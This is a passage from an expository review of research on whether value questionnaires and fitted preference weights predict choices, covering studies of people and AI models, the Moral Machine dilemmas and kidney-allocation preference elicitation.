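The largest body of evidence on value questionnaires and later behaviour concerns unethical conduct. In *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, Feldman, Chao and colleagues combined a meta-analysis of attitudes with a laboratory study of behaviour and a study of behaviour on Facebook, covering 107,087 people in total. In all three, people with higher self-enhancement scores were more inclined to behave unethically, and people with higher self-transcendence or conservation scores were less inclined to. The effect of openness to change varied with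 the context. The agreement between attitudes and observed behaviour is evidence for the direction of these relations, but not for their size.

Another meta-analysis, *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, compares the values associated with prosocial and antisocial acts. A meta-analysis by da Costa Diniz (2021), *Values and their relationship to pro-environmental engagement*, combines data from 47,660 participants on values and environmental outcomes. Earlier studies had linked self-transcendence to greener attitudes and behaviour.

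### One act or twenty

We should expect a broad score to correlate only weakly with single acts. Whether someone gives money to a beggar on a particular day depends on whether they have change, are running late or are caught in the rain. Over many acts, these accidents partly cancel out and the influence of the value adds up.

Suppose each of $n$ acts correlates $a$ with the score and $b$ with every other act. If all the acts vary equally, their sum correlates with the score at

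$$r = \frac{na}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)b}}.$$

If each act correlates 0.2 with the score ($a$) and 0.2 with every other act ($b$), the sum of five acts correlates 0.33 with the score and the sum of 20 acts about 0.41. Adding more acts can't raise the correlation above 0.45, because the acts also share causes other than the value, such as having plenty of free time. Adding up near-copies of the same act helps much less. If the 20 acts correlated 0.5 with each other, their sum would correlate only 0.28 with the score.

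These figures look less impressive as predictions. With two people picked at random, we could guess that the one with the higher benevolence score will also do more good. If scores and behaviour are normally distributed, this guess will be right about 56% of the time for a single act and 63% of the time for the sum of 20 acts. A questionnaire may therefore be nearly useless for predicting what someone will do on a given afternoon, even if it is useful for predicting how they will behave over a year.

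The other remedy is to keep the single behaviour and ask a narrower question about it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which broad personality traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with specific behaviours in people, while an intention to perform a specific behaviour correlates about 0.47 with performing it. A fair test of an AI model's questionnaire answers also has to allow for this difference.

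### The same questionnaire for people and AI models

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave the 40 portraits to ten AI models and to people in the United States, then compared the scores with decisions in everyday dilemmas. The dilemmas came from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. For each post, two AI models each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers grouped these actions into 15,000 four-option questions, called VALACT-15K.

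In one post, a parent is upset that the father of their three-year-old is taking the boy to his new partner's house without discussing it first. The options include insisting on being consulted about all such plans in future, proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed, and focusing on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle.

Of the 55 people recruited, 47 passed the attention checks. They filled in the questionnaire and then each answered just over a hundred dilemmas. The researchers counted how often the action tied to each of the ten values was chosen and compared these counts with the ten questionnaire scores. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

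Unlike the correlations in the previous section, these compare average profiles across the ten values, so they measure whether the values a group rates highly are also the ones it acts on most. They don't show whether a person with a high benevolence score chooses more benevolent actions than someone with a low one. They are also very imprecise, because each comparison has only ten points. If the ten values were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.41 would run from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the difference between people and models may be due to chance.

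Random answering is unlikely to explain the weak match. When the same dilemma came up twice with its options in a different order, people gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. This inconsistency would limit any prediction of a single answer, but the average profile is based on about 5,000 answers, so most of the noise cancels out. The models also understood the options. When the researchers told four of them which value to look for, they picked the matching action 88.7% of the time on average.

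More likely, some actions were simply better advice. Proposing a meeting is sensible whatever one's values, so its popularity is weak evidence of how much the choosers care about the value behind it. This would explain why the choice profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher, and why the models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the average for people, although individual people differed enormously. Huang and colleagues attribute the similarity between models to alignment training, which may contribute, but the people had no such training. For predicting how often a model will pick each value's action, another model's choices are much more useful than the first model's questionnaire.

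### Agreeing with a value and choosing an action

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, matched the questions to the choices more closely. They asked seven AI models about 56 of Schwartz's more specific values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 contexts that combined 12 countries with 11 topics. Each model stated how far it agreed with a value in a given context, such as health in Nigeria, and separately chose between two AI-written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The framework, called ValueActionLens, has a dataset of 14,784 actions.

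Shen and colleagues conclude that the models' stated values and actions are substantially misaligned. Their main measure, the F1 score, ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and they estimate that random answers would score about 0.3. Yet the stated value and the chosen action disagreed in only 14% to 19% of cases. Both results are correct, because the F1 score here ignores every case where the model agreed with the value and then acted on it. If $d$ is the number of cases where the model rejected the value both times and $m$ is the number of mismatches,

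$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{2d + m}.$$

Models agreed with most values, so $d$ was small, and even a modest number of mismatches produced a low score.

However, the mismatch rate makes stated values look more predictive than they are, because a very simple rule does about as well. Based on the published figures, always predicting the action that expresses the value would be wrong about 16% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, the same as predicting from its stated values. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the rule would be wrong only about 3% of the time, while predictions from its stated values were wrong 19% of the time. Predictions from stated values were more accurate than the rule for some models, including Claude Sonnet 4, but only by two or three percentage points.

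Some of the mismatches may come from the actions themselves. Annotators from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 and judged 88% of them correct, so about one in eight may not have expressed the intended attitude to the value. In one mismatch that Shen and colleagues highlight, a model endorsed loyalty in the context of religion in the United States, but chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them rather than support them in every instance. Many loyal people would do the same. A value profile written in words could include the limits of someone's loyalty, which agreement with the single word "loyal" leaves out.

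### Rating the options before choosing between them

The match is closer still when a model first rates the same options it will later choose between. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 configurations, each an AI model with fixed settings, on 5,144 situations from four existing collections. Each configuration rated every option separately, chose between pairs of options in both orders, and wrote its own short answer with no options shown. It later chose between that answer and the options written by others.

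Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. The median configuration chose the higher-rated option about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Ratings and choices were positively related for all 17 in all four collections, and for ten the relation also passed every check the researchers had set in advance. Ratings of particular options therefore help predict later choices between them.

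Whether the same ten-value profile lies behind the ratings, choices and free answers is much less clear. The researchers used an AI model to work out which values each option or answer supported, and then compared the order of the ten values:

| Comparison | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |

Scores on the 40-portrait questionnaire were almost uncorrelated with the free answers (0.04 across 14 configurations). One model, GLM-4.7, favoured stimulation and benevolence in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free answers, so an average of the three would not fit any of them.

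The weaker correlations may partly reflect the labelling. The main labelling system found no values in nearly half of the free answers, while another found several in almost every one. No configuration had enough labelled answers in all four collections to meet the researchers' standard. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore leave open whether there is a shared profile and recommend reporting the profiles separately.

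The models also strongly preferred their own answers to the options written by others. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model always chose its own answer in both orders, the median for the 17 configurations with enough data was 0.79. A model may recognise its own style, or its answer may fit the situation better. Either way, a list of ten values would not capture what decides these choices.

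### Broad traits and specific intentions

The most direct test of how much the question matters compares two kinds of questionnaire on the same behaviour. An earlier paper, *The Personality Illusion* (2025), gave 12 AI models five behavioural tasks and compared the results with their scores on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The trait scores formed coherent profiles but did not predict the models' behaviour. Broad traits also predict single behaviours poorly in people, so the questionnaire could have been at fault rather than the models.

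Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the comparison on 11 models and four tasks, adding questions about the specific behaviour. For a card game that rewards risk-taking, a model might answer a Big Five question about whether it is cautious in general and a specific question about whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. The researchers ran each model 54 times per task, varying the settings and instructions, and tested whether runs with higher self-reports also showed more of the behaviour.

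| Task | Specific question | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating confidence honestly | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to social pressure | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risky card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

On the first three tasks, no Big Five trait correlated above 0.07 with behaviour, even in the same conversation. Answers to the specific questions correlated much more strongly there, though the highest correlation came from a question about an attitude rather than an intention.

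A self-report in the same conversation can influence the behaviour it is supposed to predict. The specific questions had opposed versions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever approach they had just considered. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive overall correlation between self-report and behaviour. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

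No questionnaire could have predicted well how much a model would give in to social pressure in a separate conversation, because that behaviour was not stable between conversations (the correlation was −0.02). The models' self-reports were fairly stable. Stereotyping was almost perfectly repeatable, and models that reported stronger intentions to avoid bias showed more bias. Reported intentions can therefore predict stereotyping, but only if the person using them already knows that the relationship is reversed. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this reversal because similar ones occur in people.

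All these correlations compare runs of one model, so they test whether differences in its answers from run to run predict differences in its later behaviour. A questionnaire could fail this test and still show which of two models takes more risks. The results therefore do not rule out comparing models by their stated preferences, including narrower preferences such as those among named charities.

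Giving the models personas did not make their self-reports better predictors of their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues assigned them 30 character descriptions, which generally made the self-reports more stable between conversations. But no model that had lacked a positive correlation between self-report and behaviour gained one, and on the honesty task the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A developer who gives a model a cautious persona and then checks it with a questionnaire may get convincingly cautious answers from a model that takes as many risks as before.

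## The Moral Machine: weights fitted to millions of dilemmas

Users of the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at MIT launched in 2016, answer questions about specific dilemmas instead of general aims. In each one, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed, and it will kill one of two groups of one to five characters. The user clicks the outcome they prefer. The twenty kinds of character include a girl, an old man, a doctor, a criminal and a cat.

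*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was random, and each of the others focused on a single difference between the two groups at risk: gender, age, fitness, social status, species or number. The software also randomly varied which group the car was heading for, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The users were self-selected, and probably know and care more about technology than most people.

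The researchers summarised the answers in nine numbers, one for each factor. Each number is the difference between the chance of sparing characters with an attribute and that of sparing characters with its opposite, averaged over everything else. For age it was 0.49, so users spared the young in about three-quarters of the dilemmas that set them against the old. Users also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

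These nine averages are useful for comparing choosers. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, measures how far AI models' averages are from people's. But two choosers with the same nine averages could still disagree about many dilemmas, because the averages don't show whom each would spare when the young person is crossing illegally and the old one is not.

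### One weight per character

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the answers to fit weights. They kept the 15,226,477 decisions in which both groups were pedestrians and began with an additive model that has one weight for each kind of character. They then added a penalty if the car would have to swerve to save the group, and another if the group was crossing illegally:

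$$v(\text{group}) = \sum_i u_i n_i + \lambda_1\,[\text{must swerve}] + \lambda_2\,[\text{crossing illegally}].$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of characters of kind $i$, $u_i$ is their weight, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The logistic rule turns the difference between the two groups' values into a probability.

The researchers fitted the models on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested them on the rest, keeping all the answers to a dilemma in the same set. The test dilemmas were therefore new combinations of familiar characters. Many of the smaller groups of characters had probably also appeared in training, paired with different groups, so the test mixes new pairings of familiar groups with groups that were not in the training data.

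| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Character weights and both penalties | 75.6% |
| With six terms for the main difference between the groups | 76.0% |
| With terms for further differences | 76.4% |
| With two-way interactions | 76.4% |
| With three-way interactions (final model) | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
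| Lookup table, not tested out of sample | 80.4% |

Character weights alone close 72% of the gap between guessing and the lookup table, and the final model closes 88%. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers scored the table on the same answers it had stored. The table's score is a ceiling only for predictors that know nothing about the user, and disagreement between users helps keep it below 100%. Almost nobody saw the same dilemma twice, so the data cannot separate disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency.

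More powerful models have not improved much on these figures. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on Moral Machine answers. It was 77.1% accurate on held-out scenarios, and their best version reached 77.5%. They used a different subset of the data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the remaining errors come mostly from differences between users rather than from the formula.

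Rough weights do much worse here than in the studies of expert judgment. In an earlier analysis of 12.5 million of the decisions, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a model with equal weights for all characters was 57.1% accurate. Giving humans one weight and animals another raised this to 63.0%, and giving each kind of character its own weight raised it to 73.2%. Many Moral Machine choices, such as one between an old man and a boy, are ties under equal weights.

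The neural network predicted choices better than the weighted sums only when trained on more than about 100,000 answers. With the number of answers a large laboratory experiment collects, the weighted sums were more accurate.

### Where adding up the characters fails

Agrawal and colleagues tried to improve the weighted sum by looking for dilemmas that it predicted badly. Comparing its predictions with users' answers helped less than they had hoped, because the largest gap seemed to come from a fault in the data. In this dilemma, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 users chose to kill the humans, compared with between 11% and 26% in 44 similar dilemmas. With 649 answers, chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference, so something probably went wrong when the website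 collected the answers.

They therefore compared the weighted sum with the neural network, which learns from similar dilemmas as well and is less easily misled by one strange result. It predicted that 17% would kill the humans. Where the two models disagreed most, the network was usually much closer to the answers. These examples are from the earlier analysis, and its weighted sum includes both penalties:

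| In the car's path | On the other side | Users who saved the one in the car's path | Weighted sum's prediction | Neural network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman, crossing illegally | Cat, crossing legally | 77.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| Old woman, crossing illegally | Cat, crossing legally | 67.0% | 30.6% | 62.2% |
| Old woman, crossing legally | Girl, crossing illegally | 26.8% | 57.0% | 26.9% |
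| Man | Boy | 11.3% | 41.7% | 9.7% |

In the first row, the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing add up to more than the difference between the woman's weight and the cat's, so the weighted sum favours the cat. Most users apparently thought a human should be saved over an animal, whoever is breaking the law. The researchers added a term that favours the humans whenever a dilemma is between humans and animals, and another that favours the young when it is between old and young.

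With the new term, the model overpredicted how often users would save criminals. Depending on the crossing signal and the car's position, users saved a man over a dog 66% to 85% of the time, but a criminal over a dog only 37% to 56% of the time. Criminals already had a lower weight than other humans, but this was not enough to explain the difference, so the model needed a separate term for dilemmas between criminals and animals.

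**Children crossing illegally** caused a different error. When the car was heading for a girl who was crossing illegally, 66% of users saved her over an old woman. With a woman added to each side, only 53% saved the girl's side. A weighted sum predicts no change, because the two added women cancel out. When the girl's side was crossing legally, adding the women only lowered the share who saved it from 89% to 87%.

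Agrawal and colleagues suggest that users excuse children who break the law because they may not know any better, but don't excuse the adult with them. The measured weight of illegality depends on who else is there, as holists about reasons expect.

Searching for such interactions automatically did not work as well as adding six well-chosen terms, which gave an accuracy of 76.0%. The researchers started the search with 1,562 features, including interactions between any two or three of the basic attributes, and repeatedly dropped those with no clear effect. The final model had 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8%. No interaction between two or three characters can express "humans against animals", because it depends on every character on both sides.

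The final model has just over 200 weights, and they are hard to interpret one at a time. Users valued a man more than a dog, for example, but the two have almost the same character weight (0.339 and 0.333). Most of the difference comes from a separate term for humans against animals, which adds 1.034 to the man's side when the two face each other. A profile containing only the twenty character weights would badly misrepresent the users' values.

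### Small average gains and large errors

The six added terms raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, or one more correct prediction in every 250. This figure may understate their value, because the weighted sum had been wrong by more than 35 points about the pregnant woman and the cat.

Such errors barely affect average accuracy because each dilemma makes up a tiny part of the data. In one dilemma with 2,541 answers, the weighted sum predicted a 70% chance of an outcome that only 30% of users chose. Correcting that prediction would make it right for about 1,000 more answers, which would raise overall accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points.

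Accuracy also doesn't reflect the error about the man and the boy, because it counts only the predicted winner. The weighted sum gave the man a 42% chance of being saved, and only 11% of users saved him, but the model's prediction of the boy still counts as fully correct.

The final model is as accurate on average as the neural network, but it still makes some large errors. In one dilemma with 175 answers, it predicted that 56% of users would choose an outcome that 27% chose, while the network predicted 28%. An engineer who wants to know how people would judge a particular kind of accident should therefore check the predictions for that kind, because the average accuracy is a poor guide to them.

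### Three follow-up experiments

Patterns found by searching through millions of answers may be accidents of the data, so Agrawal and colleagues wrote down three predictions in advance and tested them on new people. They recruited 2,086 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and showed each of them 28 dilemmas, 14 of which tested the predictions.

In the experiment on criminals, participants chose between a dog and a human who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal less often than the others in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points. Moral Machine users showed the same pattern, but the percentages were very different. When the car was heading for a criminal who was crossing illegally, 37% of Moral Machine users saved him over the dog, compared with 63% of the new participants. Weights fitted to the Moral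 Machine users would have wrongly predicted that most of the new participants would save the dog.

The experiment on children tested whether adding an adult to each side mattered only when the children's side was crossing illegally. Three of the four differences that the researchers had predicted were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they had predicted no difference showed none. The differences were 5 to 8 points, about half as large as in the original data. (The paper's table gives them in the opposite direction from its text, probably because someone swapped the column headings.)

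The third experiment examined what people assume when there is no crossing signal. When the car was heading for a woman with a man on the other side, or for an athlete with a large person on the other side, participants treated the missing signal as roughly halfway between legal and illegal crossing. When the car was heading for the man or the large person, participants saved that person much less often than the halfway point. Only 14% saved a man in the car's path when there was no signal, compared with an average of 25% across the legal and illegal cases. All eight results matched the predictions. The researchers suggest that people who want to save the woman find it convenient to assume that the man was at fault.

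These experiments confirm the interactions, at least for dilemmas of this type. They don't measure how accurately the fitted weights predict the new participants' choices, but the results for criminals suggest that the weights would need adjusting.

### Predicting one person from eight answers

All the weights so far describe groups of people. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) tried to predict the judgments of individuals. They took the first 13 judgments of 10,000 Moral Machine users, fitted a model to the first eight judgments of each person in a sample, and tested it on the other five.

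The researchers described the characters by 18 features, such as being young, female or a doctor, and gave each respondent a weight for every feature. Eight either-or answers are far too few to estimate one respondent's 18 weights, and some respondents may never have seen a dilemma with a doctor in it. The researchers therefore used a hierarchical model, which assumes that each respondent's weights vary around a group average and estimates that average from everyone in the sample.

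The invented figures below show how this works for a single weight. Suppose the group's average weight for youth is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between people. One person's answers on their own suggest a weight of 3.0, but with so few answers the standard error is 1.0. The model weights each source by one over its squared uncertainty, which gives the group four times as much influence:

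$$\frac{4 \times 1.0 + 1 \times 3.0}{5} = 1.4.$$

As the person answers more questions, the estimate moves towards what their own answers suggest. The model also learns which weights tend to rise and fall together. If people who care a lot about saving babies usually also care about saving pregnant women, a few answers about babies help predict a choice about a pregnant woman.

Kim and colleagues compared this hierarchical model with one that gave everyone the same feature weights, one that gave everyone the same character weights, and one that estimated each person's weights without using anyone else's answers. The hierarchical model was the most accurate, so sharing data and allowing people to differ both helped. Its accuracy improved as the sample grew from 4 people to 128, while that of the model that treated each person separately did not, because other people's answers could not affect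 it. The accuracies were published only as a graph, without percentages.

The model's probabilities also helped indicate which dilemmas were difficult. In a separate sample, 1,727 American users took longer to decide when the model's predicted chance of swerving was close to 50%.

Borrowing information from a group to estimate one person's weights makes unusual people look more ordinary than they are. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) questioned whether people's weights cluster so closely around an average, and found that allowing larger differences between people improved the predictions. Sivill used data from a German virtual-reality study in which 201 people chose, over a series of drives, which lane to take when there were people in both.

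The hierarchical model predicted 82% of held-out choices in that study. Accuracy rose to 85.5% when the model also used each driver's answers to general ethical questions, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others, though this result varied a lot between test samples. The method therefore worked in another setting, but because Sivill fitted new weights to the driving choices, the study does not show that weights from the website can predict how people drive.

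*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) fitted separate weights for 1.3 million Moral Machine users and reports a much higher figure, 98.2% accuracy. This is how often a single combined model picked the same outcome as a vote among all the fitted individual models. It doesn't measure how well any of these models predicts a person's next answer.

### What the format leaves out

The researchers chose the attributes before anyone answered, so they cannot use the data to find a value that the characters do not represent. Users might care whether a pedestrian is their own child, or whether the car is only 80% sure to kill someone, but the dilemmas included neither factor and presented every character's identity and fate as certain.

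Choosing attributes is harder when the dilemmas are less uniform. Sivill tried the hierarchical model on 20 dilemmas, ranging from coma patients to bear attacks, and had to invent features that applied to all of them. Accuracy rose as the number of features increased to seven, then fell, and with eleven the model could not produce stable estimates.

The choices are also hypothetical, and a user can make 13 of them in a few minutes. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change once self-driving cars make such decisions and kill real people, because the public will then be thinking about identified victims.

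Finally, the held-out dilemmas came from the same software as the training ones, and most of its dilemmas focus on a single difference between the groups. Real accidents would often involve mixed groups. Suppose a woman and a man are on one side and a woman and a dog are on the other, with no difference in who is crossing legally. The term that favours humans does not apply, because there is a human on both sides. Apart from the penalty for swerving, the final model then compares 0.339 for the man with 0.333 for the dog and predicts a near tie, but people's choices are very unlikely to be so evenly split.

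## Kidney allocation: repeated choices and interviews

The kidney allocator in the earlier examples is fictional, but researchers have fitted weights to real people's answers about who should get a kidney. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses such weights in a program that matches patients with donors.

The program runs a simulated kidney exchange for patients who can't use the kidney of a willing donor, such as a spouse. Two patients can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient. When several sets of swaps would help the same number of patients, the program has to pick one.

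The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes ought to count. Eighty mentioned age, 53 mentioned health behaviour such as drinking, 44 mentioned general health, and only 18 mentioned dependents. The researchers then described eight patients using two ages, two levels of past drinking, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people chose between the two patients in each of the 28 possible pairs.

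The researchers used these 8,092 answers to estimate Bradley–Terry scores in two ways. One method gave each patient a separate score, and the other calculated the scores from three weights, one per attribute. In a Bradley–Terry model, a patient's chance of being chosen is their score divided by the sum of the two patients' scores.

| Patient | Separate scores | Scores from three weights |
|---|---|---|
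| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

(The paper's own table appears to list the second set of scores against the wrong patients. The order above is the only one that fits three fixed weights and also matches the separate scores.)

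The two methods give the same ranking, so three weights work nearly as well here as eight outcome utilities. On the logistic scale, being 30 instead of 70 adds about 2.4 points, light drinking 2.0 and not having cancer 1.2. The researchers did not test either set of scores on held-out choices. Each attribute had only two levels, so the data cannot show whether each extra year of age counts the same.

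### What the weights changed

The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants and uses the scores only to break ties. The researchers would not use the scores to choose between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another, because nobody had answered questions like that.

In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients got a match with or without the scores. All eight kinds of patient had roughly the same chance without the scores, but with them the program matched the top-ranked kind nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind. Almost all of the change was among patient-donor pairs whose blood types are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient, because other pairs usually found a match anyway.

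The sizes of the scores hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced them with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the program matched nearly the same proportions of each kind of patient. A ranking would have been enough for this use, so the simulations don't show whether the weights measured people's trade-offs accurately.

One set of scores for everyone also hides disagreement. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, estimated how the weights vary across people and drew a new set at random for each pair that joined the exchange. Patients matched this way ranked higher on average in the sampled preferences (3.24 out of 8, where 1 is best) than patients matched with a single set of scores (3.66). Some of that advantage is built in, because the program chose matches using the same sampled preferences that Freedman used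 to judge them.

### Asking the same question again

Each of the 289 people saw each pair only once, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement came from people wavering. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured such wavering by repeating some questions.

The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices between two patients. Six of these choices came up in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. Three of the six were meant to be easy and three controversial. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and which patient was on the left, so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated choices. The analysis covers the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and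 52 in the second.

A person's stability on a repeated case is the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so it can't be lower than 50%. These are the controversial cases from the second study:

| Patient A | Patient B | Answers for A | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 25 years, 2 elderly dependents, 5 years waiting, could work 10 hours a week, normal weight | Gains 20 years, 1 elderly dependent, 7 years waiting, 30 hours, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% |
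| Gains 10 years, 1 elderly dependent, 5 years waiting, 20 hours, underweight | Gains 20 years, no elderly dependents, 3 years waiting, 40 hours, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Gains 5 years, no elderly dependents, 7 years waiting, 20 hours, normal weight | Gains 10 years, 2 elderly dependents, 3 years waiting, 30 hours, obese | 71.9% | 87.9% |

On the easy cases, average stability was at least 99%. In the first study, stability was 89.7% on the only case that really divided people. People therefore departed from their usual answer about 10% to 14% of the time on the divisive cases, though the paper's abstract gives a wider range of 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six cases.

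In the second row, the answers split almost evenly, mostly because people disagreed with each other. If everyone had chosen at random, a person who answered 20 times would typically have had a stability of about 59%, not 86%.

### A ceiling on fixed predictions

A profile with fixed weights can't predict when someone will depart from their usual answer, so on the three controversial cases it can correctly predict at most about 86% to 88% of answers on average. The true limit is probably slightly lower, because the researchers identified each person's usual answer from the same answers they used to measure stability.

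Predicting from one earlier answer is less accurate still, because an analyst who asks each question once doesn't know whether the answer was the person's usual one. If departures from the usual answer are random, two answers from a person who gives it 86% of the time will match only 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%, of the time.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, used these data to fit a separate model to each person on 70% of their answers, then tested it on the rest. Weighted sums were 90% accurate in the first study and 89% in the second. The second study's attributes allow more than 2,000 different patients, and each person saw at most 920, generated at random, so most of the patients in the test were new to the model.

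Across all six repeated cases, average stability was 96% in the first study and 93% in the second. The accuracy of the weighted sums seems to have been only a few percentage points below that ceiling, but the comparison is rough because the repeated cases were not a random sample of the questions.

### Models fitted to different sessions

Boerstler and colleagues also used the other answers to look for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients. These figures are for random forests, which combine many decision trees:

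| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, one session each | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people, all sessions each | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Simulated chooser with a fixed rule, one session each | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Weighted sums agreed somewhat more often but showed the same pattern. The simulated chooser in the last row always chooses consistently, yet its models still disagree on more than a tenth of pairs because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Only the remaining seven to nine percentage points of disagreement can reflect anything about the people.

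Boerstler and colleagues take that gap as evidence that people changed how they decided between sessions. But random lapses would also lower the agreement, even if a person's weights never changed, and the simulated chooser made no lapses. A simulated chooser with fixed weights and a realistic lapse rate would have been a fairer comparison.

The researchers were also surprised that people's models agreed with their own earlier models only five to seven points more than with other people's. This comparison understates people's consistency, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions. Those models had up to ten times as much data and were less affected by chance.

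### Difficulty and response time

People's choices were less stable when the fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. On the controversial cases in the second study, the gap between the scores had a correlation of 0.43 with stability. The logistic rule predicts this pattern even for someone with fixed weights. Some people may also have found the patients incommensurable and picked arbitrarily.

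Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. On the case that split people most evenly, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. The number of differences between the patients did not explain the inconsistency either. In one of the easy cases, the patients differed on all five attributes, as they did in the three controversial cases, yet people's answers were 99% stable.

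Close cases reveal the most about a trade-off, because an analyst learns little from a choice that almost any weights would predict, but the answers to them are the least reliable. This makes it harder to estimate weights from few questions. Active learning, in which a program uses earlier answers to select the next question, saves time partly by looking for informative cases. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that moral preferences may not meet the assumptions of such methods.

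### How people described their decisions

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public. Each explained three choices between patients, two of which came from the earlier research on stability.

Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or in some other way gave unequal weight to each unit of an attribute. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. The interviewers had said that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and several interviewees counted waiting time only once it reached that range. Others ignored small differences, such as two years on the waiting list, and moved on to another attribute.

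An additive model can represent a threshold by giving a patient points for the first dependent and none for later ones. Ignoring small differences between patients is harder to represent, because whether one patient's two years of waiting count then depends on how long the other has waited, and a score calculated for each patient separately can't include that.

The researchers also found weights that depended on other attributes. Two people said that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young, which is a real interaction. Another participant said that waiting time got more weight in one comparison because the patients were more alike in other ways. That could also happen with fixed weights, because waiting time is more likely to decide the result when the other differences are small, even if each year counts as much as before.

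When the choice was hard, some people decided by a single attribute, while others gave each patient points. One person counted three advantages for one patient and two for the other, then said that dependents and years of life should count for more. When the interviewers described five strategies, many people said that adding up weighted attributes was closest to what they did, but they could say only which weights were larger and couldn't give exact numbers.

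Four people changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information might change their minds. A questionnaire that records only the final choice would not show these changes or doubts.

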